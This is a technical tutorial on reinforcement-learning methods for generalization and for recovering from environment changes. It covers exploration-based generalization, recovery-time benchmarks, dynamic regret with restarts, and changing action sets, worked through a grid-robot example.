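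On Crafter, a survival game with a new world in every episode, EDE scored 11.7 per cent after a million steps, compared with 4.3 per cent for Rainbow. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to exploration, but they also changed how the learner represents distributions, doubled the batch size and removed a scheme for replaying important experiences, so these changes may explain some of it. Crafter also has no separate test worlds, so a high score shows efficient learning across many worlds, not an ability to cope with changes after training.

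The same doubt applies to some of the Procgen gains. Better exploration can raise the training score, and the test score may simply rise with it. Jiang and colleagues found that training and test scores were strongly correlated in many Procgen games, and they accept that both explanations may hold. The 5 by 5 grid is cleaner evidence because both rules did equally well in training there.

### Why should exploring one place help in another?

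In the 5 by 5 grid, the agent can walk to the test start during training, and if it does so often enough, it learns what to do there. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls such a state reachable, meaning that some policy has a non-zero chance of arriving there in training. An agent that has memorized the best move in every reachable state will pass any test that starts in one of them, without needing to generalize.

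Many changes put the agent in states it could not have reached during training. The lava world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* is an example, since no sequence of moves in the training layout shifts the bridge. Most Procgen test levels are also unreachable from the training levels, so memorizing reachable states can't be why exploration sometimes helps there.

Weltevrede and colleagues propose that exploration works like data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples so that a network stops relying on accidental features. They built four training environments on a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each environment has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. On the best routes, colour perfectly predicts the right move, so a network can learn "on blue, go down" without using the agent's position. Exploration takes the agent to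 the other arms on the same background, where that rule fails.

Over 100 runs, PPO learned all four training environments but did not consistently reach the goal in the test, which used a white background. PPO with Explore-Go, the researchers' method, learned more slowly and ended with a similar training score, but did significantly better in the test.

Explore-Go changes only how episodes begin:

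1. Draw a number of steps $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$.
2. For $k$ steps, follow a policy that ignores the task reward and only explores.
3. Treat the state the agent is now in as the start of the episode, and let it pursue the task as usual.
4. Train the agent only on the experience from step 3.

The fourth step distinguishes the method from simply exploring more. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, argue that extra states help most when the agent also learns accurate values for them, and that ordinary exploration often fails to provide these. For example, when the robot first moves up from its starting cell, Q-learning corrects the table entry for that move towards −1 plus the best entry for the cell above, which is still 0. The target is therefore −1, although the move is really worth 5, so the robot has increased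 its coverage but learned a false value. To learn the right value, it has to continue from the upper row to the charger, preferably many times, as the agent does after the exploration phase in Explore-Go.

The later paper tested this in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 200 layouts and then tested it on 200 unreachable ones, whose doorways differed from any in training. To encourage exploration, they used an intrinsic reward, a bonus added to the task reward for visiting new or poorly understood states. Their bonus was $1/\sqrt{N}$ the first time in an episode that the agent took a given action in a given state, where $N$ is the number of times it had taken that action in that state over all of training.

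Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the true value of every reachable state and compare it with the agent's estimate. Over 20 runs they found the following:

- Mixing a small share of random moves into the training data improved the test score slightly and made the value estimates worse.
- Parallel copies with different exploration weights, the component of EDE described above, covered more state–action pairs than Explore-Go. They had larger value errors and lower test scores.
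- Raising the weight on the intrinsic reward from 0.01 to 0.5 also increased coverage, again with less accurate values and lower test scores than Explore-Go.
- Explore-Go itself did worse when the agent also trained on the moves from the exploration phase.

This is good evidence that coverage alone is a poor target. It does not show that Explore-Go beats EDE, because the comparison used only one component of EDE and left out the ensemble. Weltevrede and colleagues also say their results do not fully isolate the effect of value accuracy.

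An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this. They trained the ε-greedy agent on the 5 by 5 grid with a different learning rule, Sarsa(λ), which passes each reward back along the route that led to it. From the test start, the agent did much better than it had with Q-learning, though still worse than UCB. The original failure must therefore have come partly from values that spread too slowly, and only partly from cells the agent had not visited enough.

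Explore-Go has a mixed record in larger environments. In a maze from the video game Doom, agents trained with four goal positions and were tested with 14. Explore-Go left the training score about the same and significantly improved the test score. On two tasks with simulated robot bodies, the advantage was slight and of doubtful significance when the agent received exact positions. When it received images, the advantage was clear in one of the two tasks. On Procgen, the earlier paper found possible gains in three games, possible losses in two and no significant difference in the other eleven. It attributes these results to an exploring policy that was too weak to reach interesting new starting states.

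The data-augmentation account also implies that exploration could break the link between colour and move only because training included four colours. In a single blue environment, every reachable state is blue, so the agent can't learn that colour is irrelevant, whatever it does. An engineer with only one training environment, as in the lava experiment, would probably gain more from adding a few layouts than from adding exploration.

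### When training in calmer conditions works better

Adding variety to the training environment does not always help either. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) compared two agents on each of many noisy games. One trained in the noisy game, while the other trained in the original game and met the noise only in the test. The first agent did not always do better, even though it had trained under the test conditions.

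The researchers made 60 variants of small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy variants, they added random amounts to the transition probabilities, so moves occasionally led to situations that could not follow in the original game. They trained agents with two learning rules and two exploration rules for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 500 agents. In many cases, agents trained in the noise-free game did better in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy game itself. This also happened in some variants with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport.

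Differences in which states and actions the agents experienced seem to explain part of this. Bono and colleagues measured the share of state–action pairs that only one of the two agents had visited. This share was significantly higher on average in the Pac-Man and Pong variants where the agent trained with noise did better. Where both agents had visited much the same pairs, the agent trained without noise did as well or better. Plausibly, training noise helps when it leads the agent to pairs it would not have visited without it, and otherwise only makes the values harder to learn.

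The evidence for this reading is not strong. The paper reports a correlation of 0.43 in Pac-Man between the proportion of unshared pairs and the noise-free agent's lead. Under the paper's definitions, a positive correlation means that the lead grows as the agents' exploration diverges, which contradicts the comparison of groups. The games are also small, and the main experiments used tables of values, so the effect may not carry over to large networks.

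### Keeping more than one way to do the task

Wide coverage does not help with every change, even when all the estimates were accurate before the change. Suppose the robot has learned the correct value of all 28 pairs before the crate appears on the second cell. Its table still gives "right" a value of 7 and "up", which leads to another route, a value of 5. With learning off, the robot keeps choosing "right" and pushes against the crate forever, as the robot with the nearly empty table did. The wind in the 7 by 7 grid moved the agent into cells where its estimates were still useful, but the crate makes the highest estimate wrong.

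**Maximum-entropy training** addresses this by rewarding the agent for keeping its choices varied. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t+\tau\,H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right],\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s),$$

where the entropy $H$ is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always takes the same one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much reward the agent gives up for variety. The resulting policy chooses actions roughly in proportion to $e^{Q/\tau}$. With $\tau$ = 1 and the values at the robot's starting cell, it goes right 67 per cent of the time, down 24 per cent and up 9 per cent. It practically never goes left, because the chance of choosing an action worth −100 is around $e^{-107}$. Faced with the crate, this robot will try the upper row after about 11 moves on average, without any further learning. It can do so safely only because it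 already knows about the stairs.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximum-entropy training maximizes a lower bound on the reward under the worst of a limited set of disturbances to the transitions or rewards. In one experiment, they trained a simulated robot to push an object to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy policy often steered around the obstacle, while a policy from standard training almost always ran into it. The guarantee covers only that set of disturbances, which depends on how random the policy is.

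Jiang and colleagues also trained a policy with an entropy bonus on their 5 by 5 grid. When it began from the test starting position, its performance was between that of ε-greedy and UCB. This result is weak evidence about the kind of robustness that Eysenbach and Levine studied, because the agent always took its most probable action in the test, which removed the randomness that would help it get around an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues also suspect that the gain over ε-greedy came more from learning on whole routes, as with Sarsa(λ), than from exploration.

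**Learning several distinct solutions** is a more deliberate way to get variety. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) trains one network to behave in several ways, selected by an extra input. The agent earns a bonus for behaviours that are easy to tell apart, but only when the behaviour's return is within a set margin of the best return. When conditions change, the agent tries each behaviour for one episode and keeps the one that works best. The paper tests this on simulated walking and running robots with obstacles, outside forces and temporary motor failures that did not occur in training.

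For the grid robot, the second solution would be the upper row, which takes five moves and returns 5. The designer therefore has to allow a margin of at least 2 below the best return of 7. With a margin of 1, the only other solutions waste one move against a wall and then follow the lower row, where the crate blocks them. Trying the solutions in turn is also a simple way to adapt after a change, but it is acceptable only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

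### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

The choice depends mainly on what is likely to change:

| Expected change | Method to try first | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts in, or gets pushed into, states it could have visited, and there are few enough to count | UCB | The least-tried pairs keep very low counts, or runs with equal training scores differ widely from new starting points |
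| The same, but with images or many environments | EDE | The training score stays low, as in Miner, or the test score is far below it, as in Heist |
| New environments that the agent could not have reached, with several available for training | Explore-Go | Exploration phases keep ending in similar states, or training slows with no gain on new environments |
| A known route or action may stop working | Maximum-entropy training or several solutions | The policy concentrates on one action early in training, or all the solutions depend on the same passage or motor |

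The first three methods make an agent take more unfamiliar actions in training, and none of them limits the harm those actions can do. They suit simulators, or equipment that a bad move can't damage.

Checking the value estimates as well as the coverage is worthwhile whichever method an engineer chooses. If the simulator can restart from any saved state, the engineer can pick states that the agent visited only while exploring, run its current policy from there with exploration off, and compare the returns with the estimates. If the robot's table gives −1 for a move that leads to a return of 5, more exploration of the same kind is unlikely to correct the error. The agent needs more attempts from those states, each run to the end of the task.

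Engineers can't choose settings from training scores alone, since the best and worst methods scored equally well in training on the 5 by 5 grid. In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues chose their settings on one group of unreachable layouts and reported results on another. Engineers can likewise use separate groups of environments for training, choosing settings and final testing. The group used for choosing settings should differ from the training group in the way that real conditions are expected to. If it contains only new starting points in familiar layouts, it will favour a method that fills in the table, even when the real danger is a blocked route.

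## Testing an agent on a sudden change and helping it recover

Jiang and colleagues switched learning off before they tested their agents, so the scores depended only on earlier training. Many agents keep learning after deployment, and for them a bad score just after a change may matter less than how long they take to recover. To measure that recovery time, an evaluator has to change the environment while the agent is still learning.

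### A test with an unannounced change

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the agent in one environment until its reward stops rising.
2. Change one thing, without any signal and at a moment that the agent can't predict.
3. Let the agent carry on learning, and record its reward in every episode.

In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) takes several measurements from this record. The drop is the difference between the agent's best performance before the change and its performance afterwards with learning off. The recovery time is the number of steps the agent needs to reach 95 per cent of the maximum performance in the changed environment. The final level is the performance at which it settles. Balloch also records how well the agent does after one episode of new experience.

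The robot has learned to drive along the lower row for a return of 7, and each episode ends after at most 100 moves. With learning turned off, the robot pushes against the crate when it appears until the episode ends and scores −100, a drop of 107 points. The best possible return is now 5, and the robot counts as recovered once it averages 4.75.

The maximum should come from outside the agent, for example from a second agent trained from scratch in the changed environment. If the evaluator uses the agent's own best score instead, an agent that settles on a poor solution will appear to have recovered fully.

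The first step matters because an agent that never properly learned the original task can look very adaptable. *Is Exploration All You Need* (2024) compares exploration methods on these tests and reports that many of the best performers after a change had done badly before it. This is probably because a network that has not settled is easier to retrain. The paper adds a score that averages the final reward before the change with the mean reward during the recovery period. An agent that earned 0.9 before the change and averaged 0.7 during recovery scores 0.8, while one that earned 0.3 before and averaged 0.9 during recovery scores 0.6.

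Average return over an agent's whole life is a poor substitute for these measurements. If the environment changes once in 10,000 episodes and the agent then fails 500 times in a row, its average success rate falls by only five percentage points. Run and Ding (2026) make a similar point in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* about agents that keep their weights fixed and adapt through the record of experience in their input. They call for performance curves over the agent's life, measurements of recovery after each shift, and tests of whether outdated experience misleads the agent.

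### Barriers, shortcuts and like-for-like replacements

*NovGrid* (2022) provides grid worlds for this procedure, in which the tester can choose the episode when the change happens. Balloch sorts the changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key. A delta leaves the length about the same, as when the door needs a key of another colour. The number of actions stays fixed, so these tests don't cover changes in the action set.

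The robot's crate is a barrier. Each time the robot bumps into it, the error (the bracketed term in the Q-learning correction) is −1, so the estimate for "right" keeps falling until another move has a higher one.

A tester can create a shortcut by placing the crate on the second cell during training and removing it afterwards. During training, the robot learns to use the upper row, for a return of 5. Removing the crate raises the return from the lower row back to 7 but changes nothing on the robot's usual route. At the starting cell, "up" still gives −1 and leads to a cell with a value of 6, so the error is −1 + 6 − 5 = 0. The error is also zero at every later step. The robot still updates its values in every episode, but the updates change nothing, so it can lose 2 points per episode forever.

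Trying the shortcut once may not help either. The robot's estimate for "right" is 4, because it learned that moving right wastes one move on a bump before it takes the upper route. If it now moves right at random, it enters a cell where every estimate is still 0. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the estimate for "right" changes to 4 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 4) = 1.5. The first step onto the better route therefore lowers the estimate for "right", and the robot needs several more visits to learn that the route is better.

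Experiments with much larger learners show the same failure. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) tested agents in a maze where lava blocked a short route to the goal, then became harmless. It compared PPO with DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of the world and practises inside it, and with WorldCloner, which keeps its model as symbolic rules. According to Balloch's account, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. When harmless lava instead became deadly, DreamerV2 adapted as fast as WorldCloner and faster than PPO. These results are averages of three runs, so the order may be partly due to chance. A plausible reason DreamerV2 missed the shortcut is that its model still predicted death in the lava, so practising inside the model gave it no reason to check.

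### Why a little random noise is a weak remedy

An ε-greedy agent never stops trying other actions, so in principle it will find any shortcut that its moves can reach, but this can take a very long time. With four actions and ε = 0.1, a detour that departs from the highest-valued action at each of four steps has a probability of 0.025⁴ per attempt, or about one in 2.6 million, the same as reaching the far corner of the 5 by 5 grid. With one attempt per 20-move episode, the agent would need about 51 million moves on average.

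Raising ε to 0.4 improves the odds to one in 10,000, but the agent then departs from its best-known action on 30 per cent of its moves for as long as it runs, and it discovers nothing from most of them.

More elaborate exploration methods can have the opposite problem and stop exploring once the agent masters the task. *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens. Ensembles of value estimates come to agree, so their disagreement no longer indicates uncertainty. A bonus based on visit counts falls to zero in familiar states and does not rise again when those states change.

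### A bonus for actions the agent has not tried lately

Dyna-Q+ tracks how long ago the agent last tried an action, rather than how often it has tried it. It builds on Dyna, which Sutton described in 1990. A Dyna agent learns a model of the world while it acts and uses the model to plan. In the Q-learning version, Dyna-Q, the agent remembers the reward and next state for each state-action pair it has tried. After each real move, it replays some remembered pairs and applies the Q-learning correction to them, as if it had just made those moves.

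Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the remembered reward during these replays. *Chapter 10 Dyna-Q+*, a tutorial on the method, writes the resulting reward as

$$\hat R(s,a)+\kappa\sqrt{t-\tau(s,a)}$$

where $\hat R(s,a)$ is the remembered reward, $t$ is the present time step, $\tau(s,a)$ is the step at which the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bonus. If $\kappa$ = 0.001 and the agent last tried an action 2,500 steps ago, the bonus is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. After 10,000 steps it is 0.1. When the agent tries the action again, the bonus starts again from zero.

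Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, test the method on two small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A wall with one gap lies between the start and the goal. In the blocking maze, the gap closes after 1,000 steps and another opens at the opposite end of the wall, which lengthens the best route from 10 moves to 16. Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ both stop earning reward for a while, but Dyna-Q+ finds the new gap sooner. *blocking maze planning*, a replication with 0, 5 and 50 planning steps per move, found that Dyna-Q+ was faster in all three cases.

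In the shortcut maze, the agent first learns the 16-move route. After 3,000 steps, a second gap opens that allows a 10-move route, and the old route stays open. Dyna-Q never switches to the shorter route because its model still has a wall where the gap now is, so more planning only reinforces the old route. Dyna-Q+ finds the gap and takes the shorter route.

Even a bonus of 0.05 can make an agent abandon a route to a reward of 1, because planning adds up the bonuses the agent expects to collect over time. In the agent's model, moving into the wall leaves it in the same cell, where it could collect the bonus again. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.95, an endless series of these bonuses is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. If the wall is six moves from the start, the expected value of checking it is 0.95⁶ × 1 = 0.74 at the start. The known route, with the goal 16 moves away, is worth 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46. An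 agent that has planned for long enough will therefore test the wall, even without counting the smaller bonuses on the way.

This checking reduces the agent's reward while nothing changes. In the shortcut maze, Dyna-Q+ was ahead of Dyna-Q from early on, but its lead narrowed slightly before the second gap opened, most likely because it was using moves to test walls that were still solid. For the grid robot with $\kappa$ = 0.1, once 100 steps have passed since it last tried "right", the bonus for that action exceeds the 1-point penalty for a bump. The robot thus tests the crate about every 100 steps and loses a point each time it is still there. This small loss is worthwhile if crates come and go every day, but not if they never move.

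### A comparison of eleven exploration algorithms

Dyna-Q+ needs a table of last visits, which is impractical when the states are images or sensor readings. *Is Exploration All You Need* therefore tested methods that work with neural networks. Its eleven algorithms are ten exploration methods added to PPO, and PPO by itself. The researchers tuned the settings for all the grid worlds on the original door-and-key task alone, and those for a simulated walking robot on a simpler task, swinging up a pole on a cart. They then trained the agents until most runs had converged (1 to 20 million steps) and made one of these changes:

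- **Key swap:** a different key opens the door (like-for-like).
- **Safe lava:** deadly lava becomes harmless (shortcut).
- **Deadly lava:** harmless lava becomes deadly (barrier).
- **Lava walls:** lava replaces solid walls that were safe to touch (barrier).
- **Longer thigh:** the walking robot's thigh grows from 0.15 to 0.3 metres (like-for-like).

The first four take place in NovGrid, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. The walking robot has continuous control, meaning it can set the effort of each joint to any value within a range.

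The researchers classified each method by its principle. Some methods add randomness to learning. NoisyNets, for example, adds noise to the network's weights. Others use explicit diversity, pushing the agent towards a wide range of experience. RE3 does this with an intrinsic reward for reaching states unlike those the agent has already visited. DIAYN combines both principles by training the agent in several distinguishable behaviours and choosing one at random for each episode. A third group gives the agent a separate objective. ICM, for example, rewards the agent when it fails to predict the effects of its own actions.

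Recovery times for five of the eleven, in millions of steps, were as follows:

| Method | Key swap | Deadly lava | Runs that recovered from deadly lava | Lava walls | Longer thigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.50 | 2.56 | 60% | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 | 80% | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| DIAYN | 1.52 | 3.65 | 30% | 0.54 | 1.66 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 | 30% | 0.77 | 4.18 |

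The paper concludes that explicit diversity and randomness help most consistently. For example, NoisyNets recovered from the key swap in 36 per cent fewer steps than PPO alone and from the longer thigh in half as many. The researchers suggest that its noisy weights fit the first task less tightly, so they are easier to change. They attribute ICM's poor results to its focus on the effects of the agent's own actions, which can lead it to disregard changes with other causes.

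The case for RE3 is weaker than the paper suggests. After the lava became deadly, RE3 recovered in an average of 0.90 million steps, the fastest of all eleven methods, but that average includes only runs that recovered, and only a fifth of RE3's runs did. PPO by itself recovered three times as often. With the longer thigh, RE3 was slower than PPO. An engineer who compares recovery times without checking the share of runs that recovered could easily choose the wrong method.

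The groups also overlap. Seven of the ten methods count as explicitly diverse, and three of those seven also have a separate objective. Only NoisyNets and DIAYN count as random. The comparison is therefore better evidence about particular algorithms than about principles.

### What the safe lava shows about the test itself

The 95 per cent criterion failed when the lava became safe, because the old route still worked and an agent could meet the criterion without finding the shortcut. For example, if the old route earns 0.94 and the shortcut 0.97, an agent that never changes its behaviour is already at 97 per cent of the maximum. Six algorithms, including PPO alone, had the same recovery time of 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. This was probably the first point at which the researchers measured performance.

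The paper's results conflict for this reason. One table shows GIRL and NGU, two methods with separate objectives, adapting in every run, while the text says that both failed to find the shortcut consistently. The reward curves are better evidence. They show that some algorithms earned more reward after the change than before it, and others never did. RE3, DIAYN and RIDE, which rewards actions that change the agent's surroundings a lot, did well, and NoisyNets did badly. The researchers infer that diversity matters even more for shortcuts, since an agent must both come across the new route and have a reason to explore it further.

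When the change opens a shortcut, an evaluator should record which route the agent takes, or set the threshold between the returns of the old and new routes. Even the ordinary criterion works for the grid robot, because its two routes return 5 and 7, and 5 is only 71 per cent of 7.

The researchers had also switched off exploration decay, the common practice of reducing exploration as training goes on. They say that with decay, most or all of the algorithms might have ignored the shortcut. Many deployed agents are probably more like agents trained with decay than like those in the experiment.

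### Do fast learners adapt faster?

*Is Exploration All You Need* reports that in the grid worlds, methods that learned the first task slowly tended to adapt quickly, while on the walking robot, methods that learned quickly also adapted quickly. The researchers attribute this difference to knowledge that carries over in continuous control. A walker with longer thighs still needs much the same pattern of effort, and noise leads it to try nearby actions that are close to the new best ones. In a grid world, choosing one key is not similar in this way to choosing another.

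The averages in the paper's tables give only modest support. Across the eleven algorithms, the correlation between the time to learn and the time to adapt is about −0.15 for the key swap, −0.29 for the lava walls and −0.41 for the deadly lava. With eleven points, none of these is clearly different from zero. On the walking robot the correlation is about +0.65, which is more convincing, but it comes from one change to one robot. Neither fast nor slow learning is therefore a good reason to choose a method for a grid-like task.

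Balloch's thesis reports the same experiments with some changes of emphasis. In the thesis, the differences between methods were much smaller for barriers, and randomness helped even more in continuous control than elsewhere. On the walking robot, methods that respond to differences from one moment or episode to the next did worse than methods that ignore time or work over the whole of training. Both versions support trying NoisyNets first for continuous control, and a diversity method if the likely change is a shortcut.

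### Dynamic regret and its guarantees

These experiments involve a single change. Where the environment keeps changing, researchers add up what the agent loses over its whole life. Dynamic regret is the reward lost relative to the best policy at each moment, where that policy changes over time. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, define it over $T$ steps as

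$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(J_t^{\pi_t^\star}-r_t(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

where $J_t^{\pi_t^\star}$ is the long-run average reward of the best policy for the environment as it is at step $t$, and $r_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward the agent actually receives. Ordinary (static) regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period, which is too lenient when no single policy suits all conditions.

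How small the regret can be depends on how much the environment changes. The variation budget measures this:

$$\Delta_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|r_{t+1}-r_t\|_\infty+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|P_{t+1}-P_t\|_\infty$$

Here $r_t$ and $P_t$ contain the rewards and transition probabilities for all pairs, and each term is the largest change for any one pair. When the crate arrives, moving right from the starting cell leaves the agent where it is instead of taking it to the second cell. One probability falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the budget. Removing the crate also adds 2, so a new shortcut adds as much to the budget as a new barrier.

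Jali and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows no faster than $|S|^{1/2}|A|^{1/2}\Delta_T^{1/6}T^{5/6}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also cite an earlier result that every algorithm has regret of at least order $|S|^{1/3}|A|^{1/3}\Delta_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in some environment. If the budget $\Delta_T$ stays fixed while $T$ grows, the regret per step therefore falls towards zero, but slowly, since halving its upper bound takes 64 times as many steps. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the budget grows in proportion to $T$ and neither bound per step falls.

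The algorithm achieves this by restarting at fixed intervals. Each restart erases its estimates and makes all actions equally likely, so it explores again whether or not it has detected signs of change. The best bound comes from restarting $\Delta_T^{5/6}T^{1/6}$ times. If a crate comes or goes five times in a million steps, $\Delta_T$ is 10 and the formula gives 68 restarts, one about every 15,000 steps. A second version of the algorithm doesn't need the budget in advance.

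The guarantee assumes that the agent keeps returning, in the long run, to the states that the best policy uses, whatever policy it follows and however the environment has changed. This matters for safety because it excludes irreversible errors. A robot that breaks when it falls down the stairs, for example, never returns to those states. The theory also assumes a fixed set of actions, and it measures lost reward, which equals harm only if the designer has penalized every kind of damage correctly.

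### Exploring only when reward falls

Regular restarts waste effort when nothing has changed, so several methods wait for a sign of trouble. Lin and colleagues studied agents that draw their actions from a bell curve and earn a reward only at the end of a task. They make the curve wider when the agent expects less success. For a one-step task in which the rewarded actions lie far from the agent's present aim, the best width is

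$$\sigma^*=\frac{w}{\sqrt{2\pi e}\,V}$$

where $w$ is the width of the rewarded range and $V$ the expected reward. With $w$ = 1, a fall in $V$ from 0.1 to 0.01 widens the search from 2.4 to 24.

Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, restart only when relearning should pay for itself. Their method compares the reward in a recent window of episodes, $r_C$, with the best reward in any such window, $r_B$, and the reward in the window when the agent first learned the task, $r_L$. With $n$ windows left, the agent restarts if

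$$n\,r_C<r_L+(n-1)\,r_B$$

If $r_B$ is 100, $r_L$ is 40 and $r_C$ has fallen to 70, a restart is worthwhile when more than two windows remain. A second change, the partial restart, raises each estimate only by the most its true value could have changed, instead of resetting it to the theoretical maximum. Compared with scheduled full restarts, the two changes together cut dynamic regret by 74 per cent in a randomly generated environment and by 45 per cent in one that is hard to explore. A variant that adjusts only the estimates along the path to a surprising result cut regret by 91 per cent in the second environment. Both environments were tiny, with five actions and episodes of five steps. The researchers ran each trial five times and tuned one setting beyond the range the original proof allows.

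Neither trigger responds to a shortcut. If the agent's reward stays the same, $r_C$ equals $r_B$, and the inequality reduces to $r_B<r_L$, which is false if the agent has learned anything. Lin and colleagues treat full expected success as a sign that nothing has changed, so their agent doesn't widen its search either. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their method and suggest adding occasional scheduled restarts. An engineer who expects both kinds of change similarly needs a quick response to falling reward and regular, infrequent checks even when reward is steady.

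### The cost of exploring after deployment

In all these experiments, an agent that dies in the lava starts again in the next episode, but a deployed machine that meets deadly lava may not survive its first attempt. Recovery could also be slow after deployment. The best average recovery time from the key swap was 965,000 steps, which is about 11 days of continuous work for a machine that makes one move per second.

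Restarts are especially dangerous because they erase what the robot has learned about dangerous actions along with its outdated knowledge. At the start of each of the 68 restarts, the robot has a one in four chance of choosing the stairs from its starting cell. A partial restart can avoid this if the variation budget is small, because an action with a very low estimate then stays unattractive. But Nonaka and colleagues concede that the budget is often unknown in practice, and a cautious guess brings the method close to a full restart.

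Dyna-Q+ is gentler, but its bonus has no upper limit. With $\kappa$ = 0.1, the bonus takes about 1.1 million steps to reach about 105, the level at which the robot prefers the stairs to a route worth 5. At one move per second, the robot falls down the stairs again about every 13 days. The designer could remove the bonus for actions that have already proved disastrous, but then the robot would never discover that somebody had put a gate across the stairs. That would usually be a good trade. However, it would not protect the robot from hazards it has not yet met, and a sudden change is likely to introduce some.

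Exploring in a simulator protects the machine, but the simulator won't include the change until somebody notices it and adds it. This approach works for a barrier, because the agent's falling reward alerts its operators. A shortcut, or a new danger just off the usual route, doesn't lower the reward, so the operators get no such alert and the simulator lacks the same changes the agent doesn't know about.

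## Handling actions and tools that are added, removed or altered

An agent that explored thoroughly in training may still fail when engineers add, remove or change its actions. Its policy may have no way to select a new action, or may still depend on one that was removed or changed. These changes differ from moving a wall or making lava deadly, which leave the agent's set of actions the same.

### One output per action

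A policy network usually ends in a layer with one output for each action, and each output has its own weights. The grid robot's network has four outputs, one for each move. When a technician fits the arm after training, the network has no output for it. The technician can add a fifth output, but its weights start at arbitrary values. Until further training corrects them, the robot may use the arm constantly or never, whatever the situation. Leaving the arm out of the robot's available actions avoids this, but then the robot can't shift the crate.

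Removing an action causes a different problem. Suppose the robot has learned the correct values of all 28 state–action pairs, and its operator then forbids "right" in the starting cell. If the software still offers "right", the robot keeps requesting it. If the software deletes "right" there, the robot chooses "down", which has the next highest value, 6. That value was correct only while the robot could move right on its next turn. With learning off, the robot pushes against the wall forever and never tries "up", which has a value of 5 and still leads to the charger.

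### Choosing an effect, then an action

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) splits the policy into a part that selects an effect and a part that finds an available action with roughly that effect. Only the second part depends on the number of actions.

"Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set" formalizes the problem of a growing set of actions as a lifelong Markov decision process. Every action that could ever become available is a point $e$ in a $d$-dimensional space. For a robot's moves, the point could be the distance travelled in each direction. The agent sees only a list of labels for the available actions, not the points behind them. The list starts empty, and a batch of new actions joins it before some episodes. The states, the rewards and the effects of existing actions stay the same.

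The method assumes that actions close together in this space have similar effects in every state:

$$\sum_{s'}\bigl|P(s'|s,e)-P(s'|s,e')\bigr|\le\rho\,\mathrm{dist}(e,e')$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state, $\mathrm{dist}(e,e')$ is the distance between two actions, and $\rho$ limits how fast their effects can diverge as that distance grows. This bound can fail exactly where safety matters. For example, a robot may stop at the edge of the stairs if it moves 49 centimetres but fall if it moves 50.

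Under this assumption, Chandak and colleagues prove a limit on what the agent loses by having only its present actions instead of every possible one:

$$V_{\text{all}}-V_k\le\rho\,\epsilon_k\,R_{\max}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V_{\text{all}}$ is the best return with every possible action, and $V_k$ is the best return with the actions available after $k$ changes. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and $\epsilon_k$ is the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The paper defines $\epsilon_k$ by distances between available actions, but its proof requires the definition given here. If each new batch of actions can come from anywhere in the space, $\epsilon_k$ shrinks towards zero, and later additions matter less. This gives the agent a reason to build on its old policy instead of starting again.

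The limit is loose, however. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, as in the paper's maze experiment, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 9,900, but the returns of two policies can differ by at most $200R_{\max}$. The limit is therefore informative only if $\rho\epsilon_k$ is below about 0.02, on a scale where two completely different effects are 2 apart.

Their algorithm, LAICA, takes four steps whenever new actions arrive:

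1. Keep everything the agent has learned, and add parameters for the new actions only to the part that turns effects into actions.
2. Take random actions from the whole available list, and record each state, action and next state.
3. Train an inverse model, which looks at two successive states and produces a code for the effect. At the same time, train the action-finding part to recover from that code the action the agent really took.
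4. Freeze the action-finding part, and improve the effect-choosing part by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Step 3 uses no reward, so it usually needs far fewer samples than step 4. If $q$ is the inverse model and $h$ the action-finding part, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim q(\cdot|s,s')}\left[\ln h(a|e)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|s,s')\,\|\,p\big)$$

The first term is high when $h$ recovers the right action. The second term keeps the codes close to a fixed bell-shaped distribution $p$, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly it does so.

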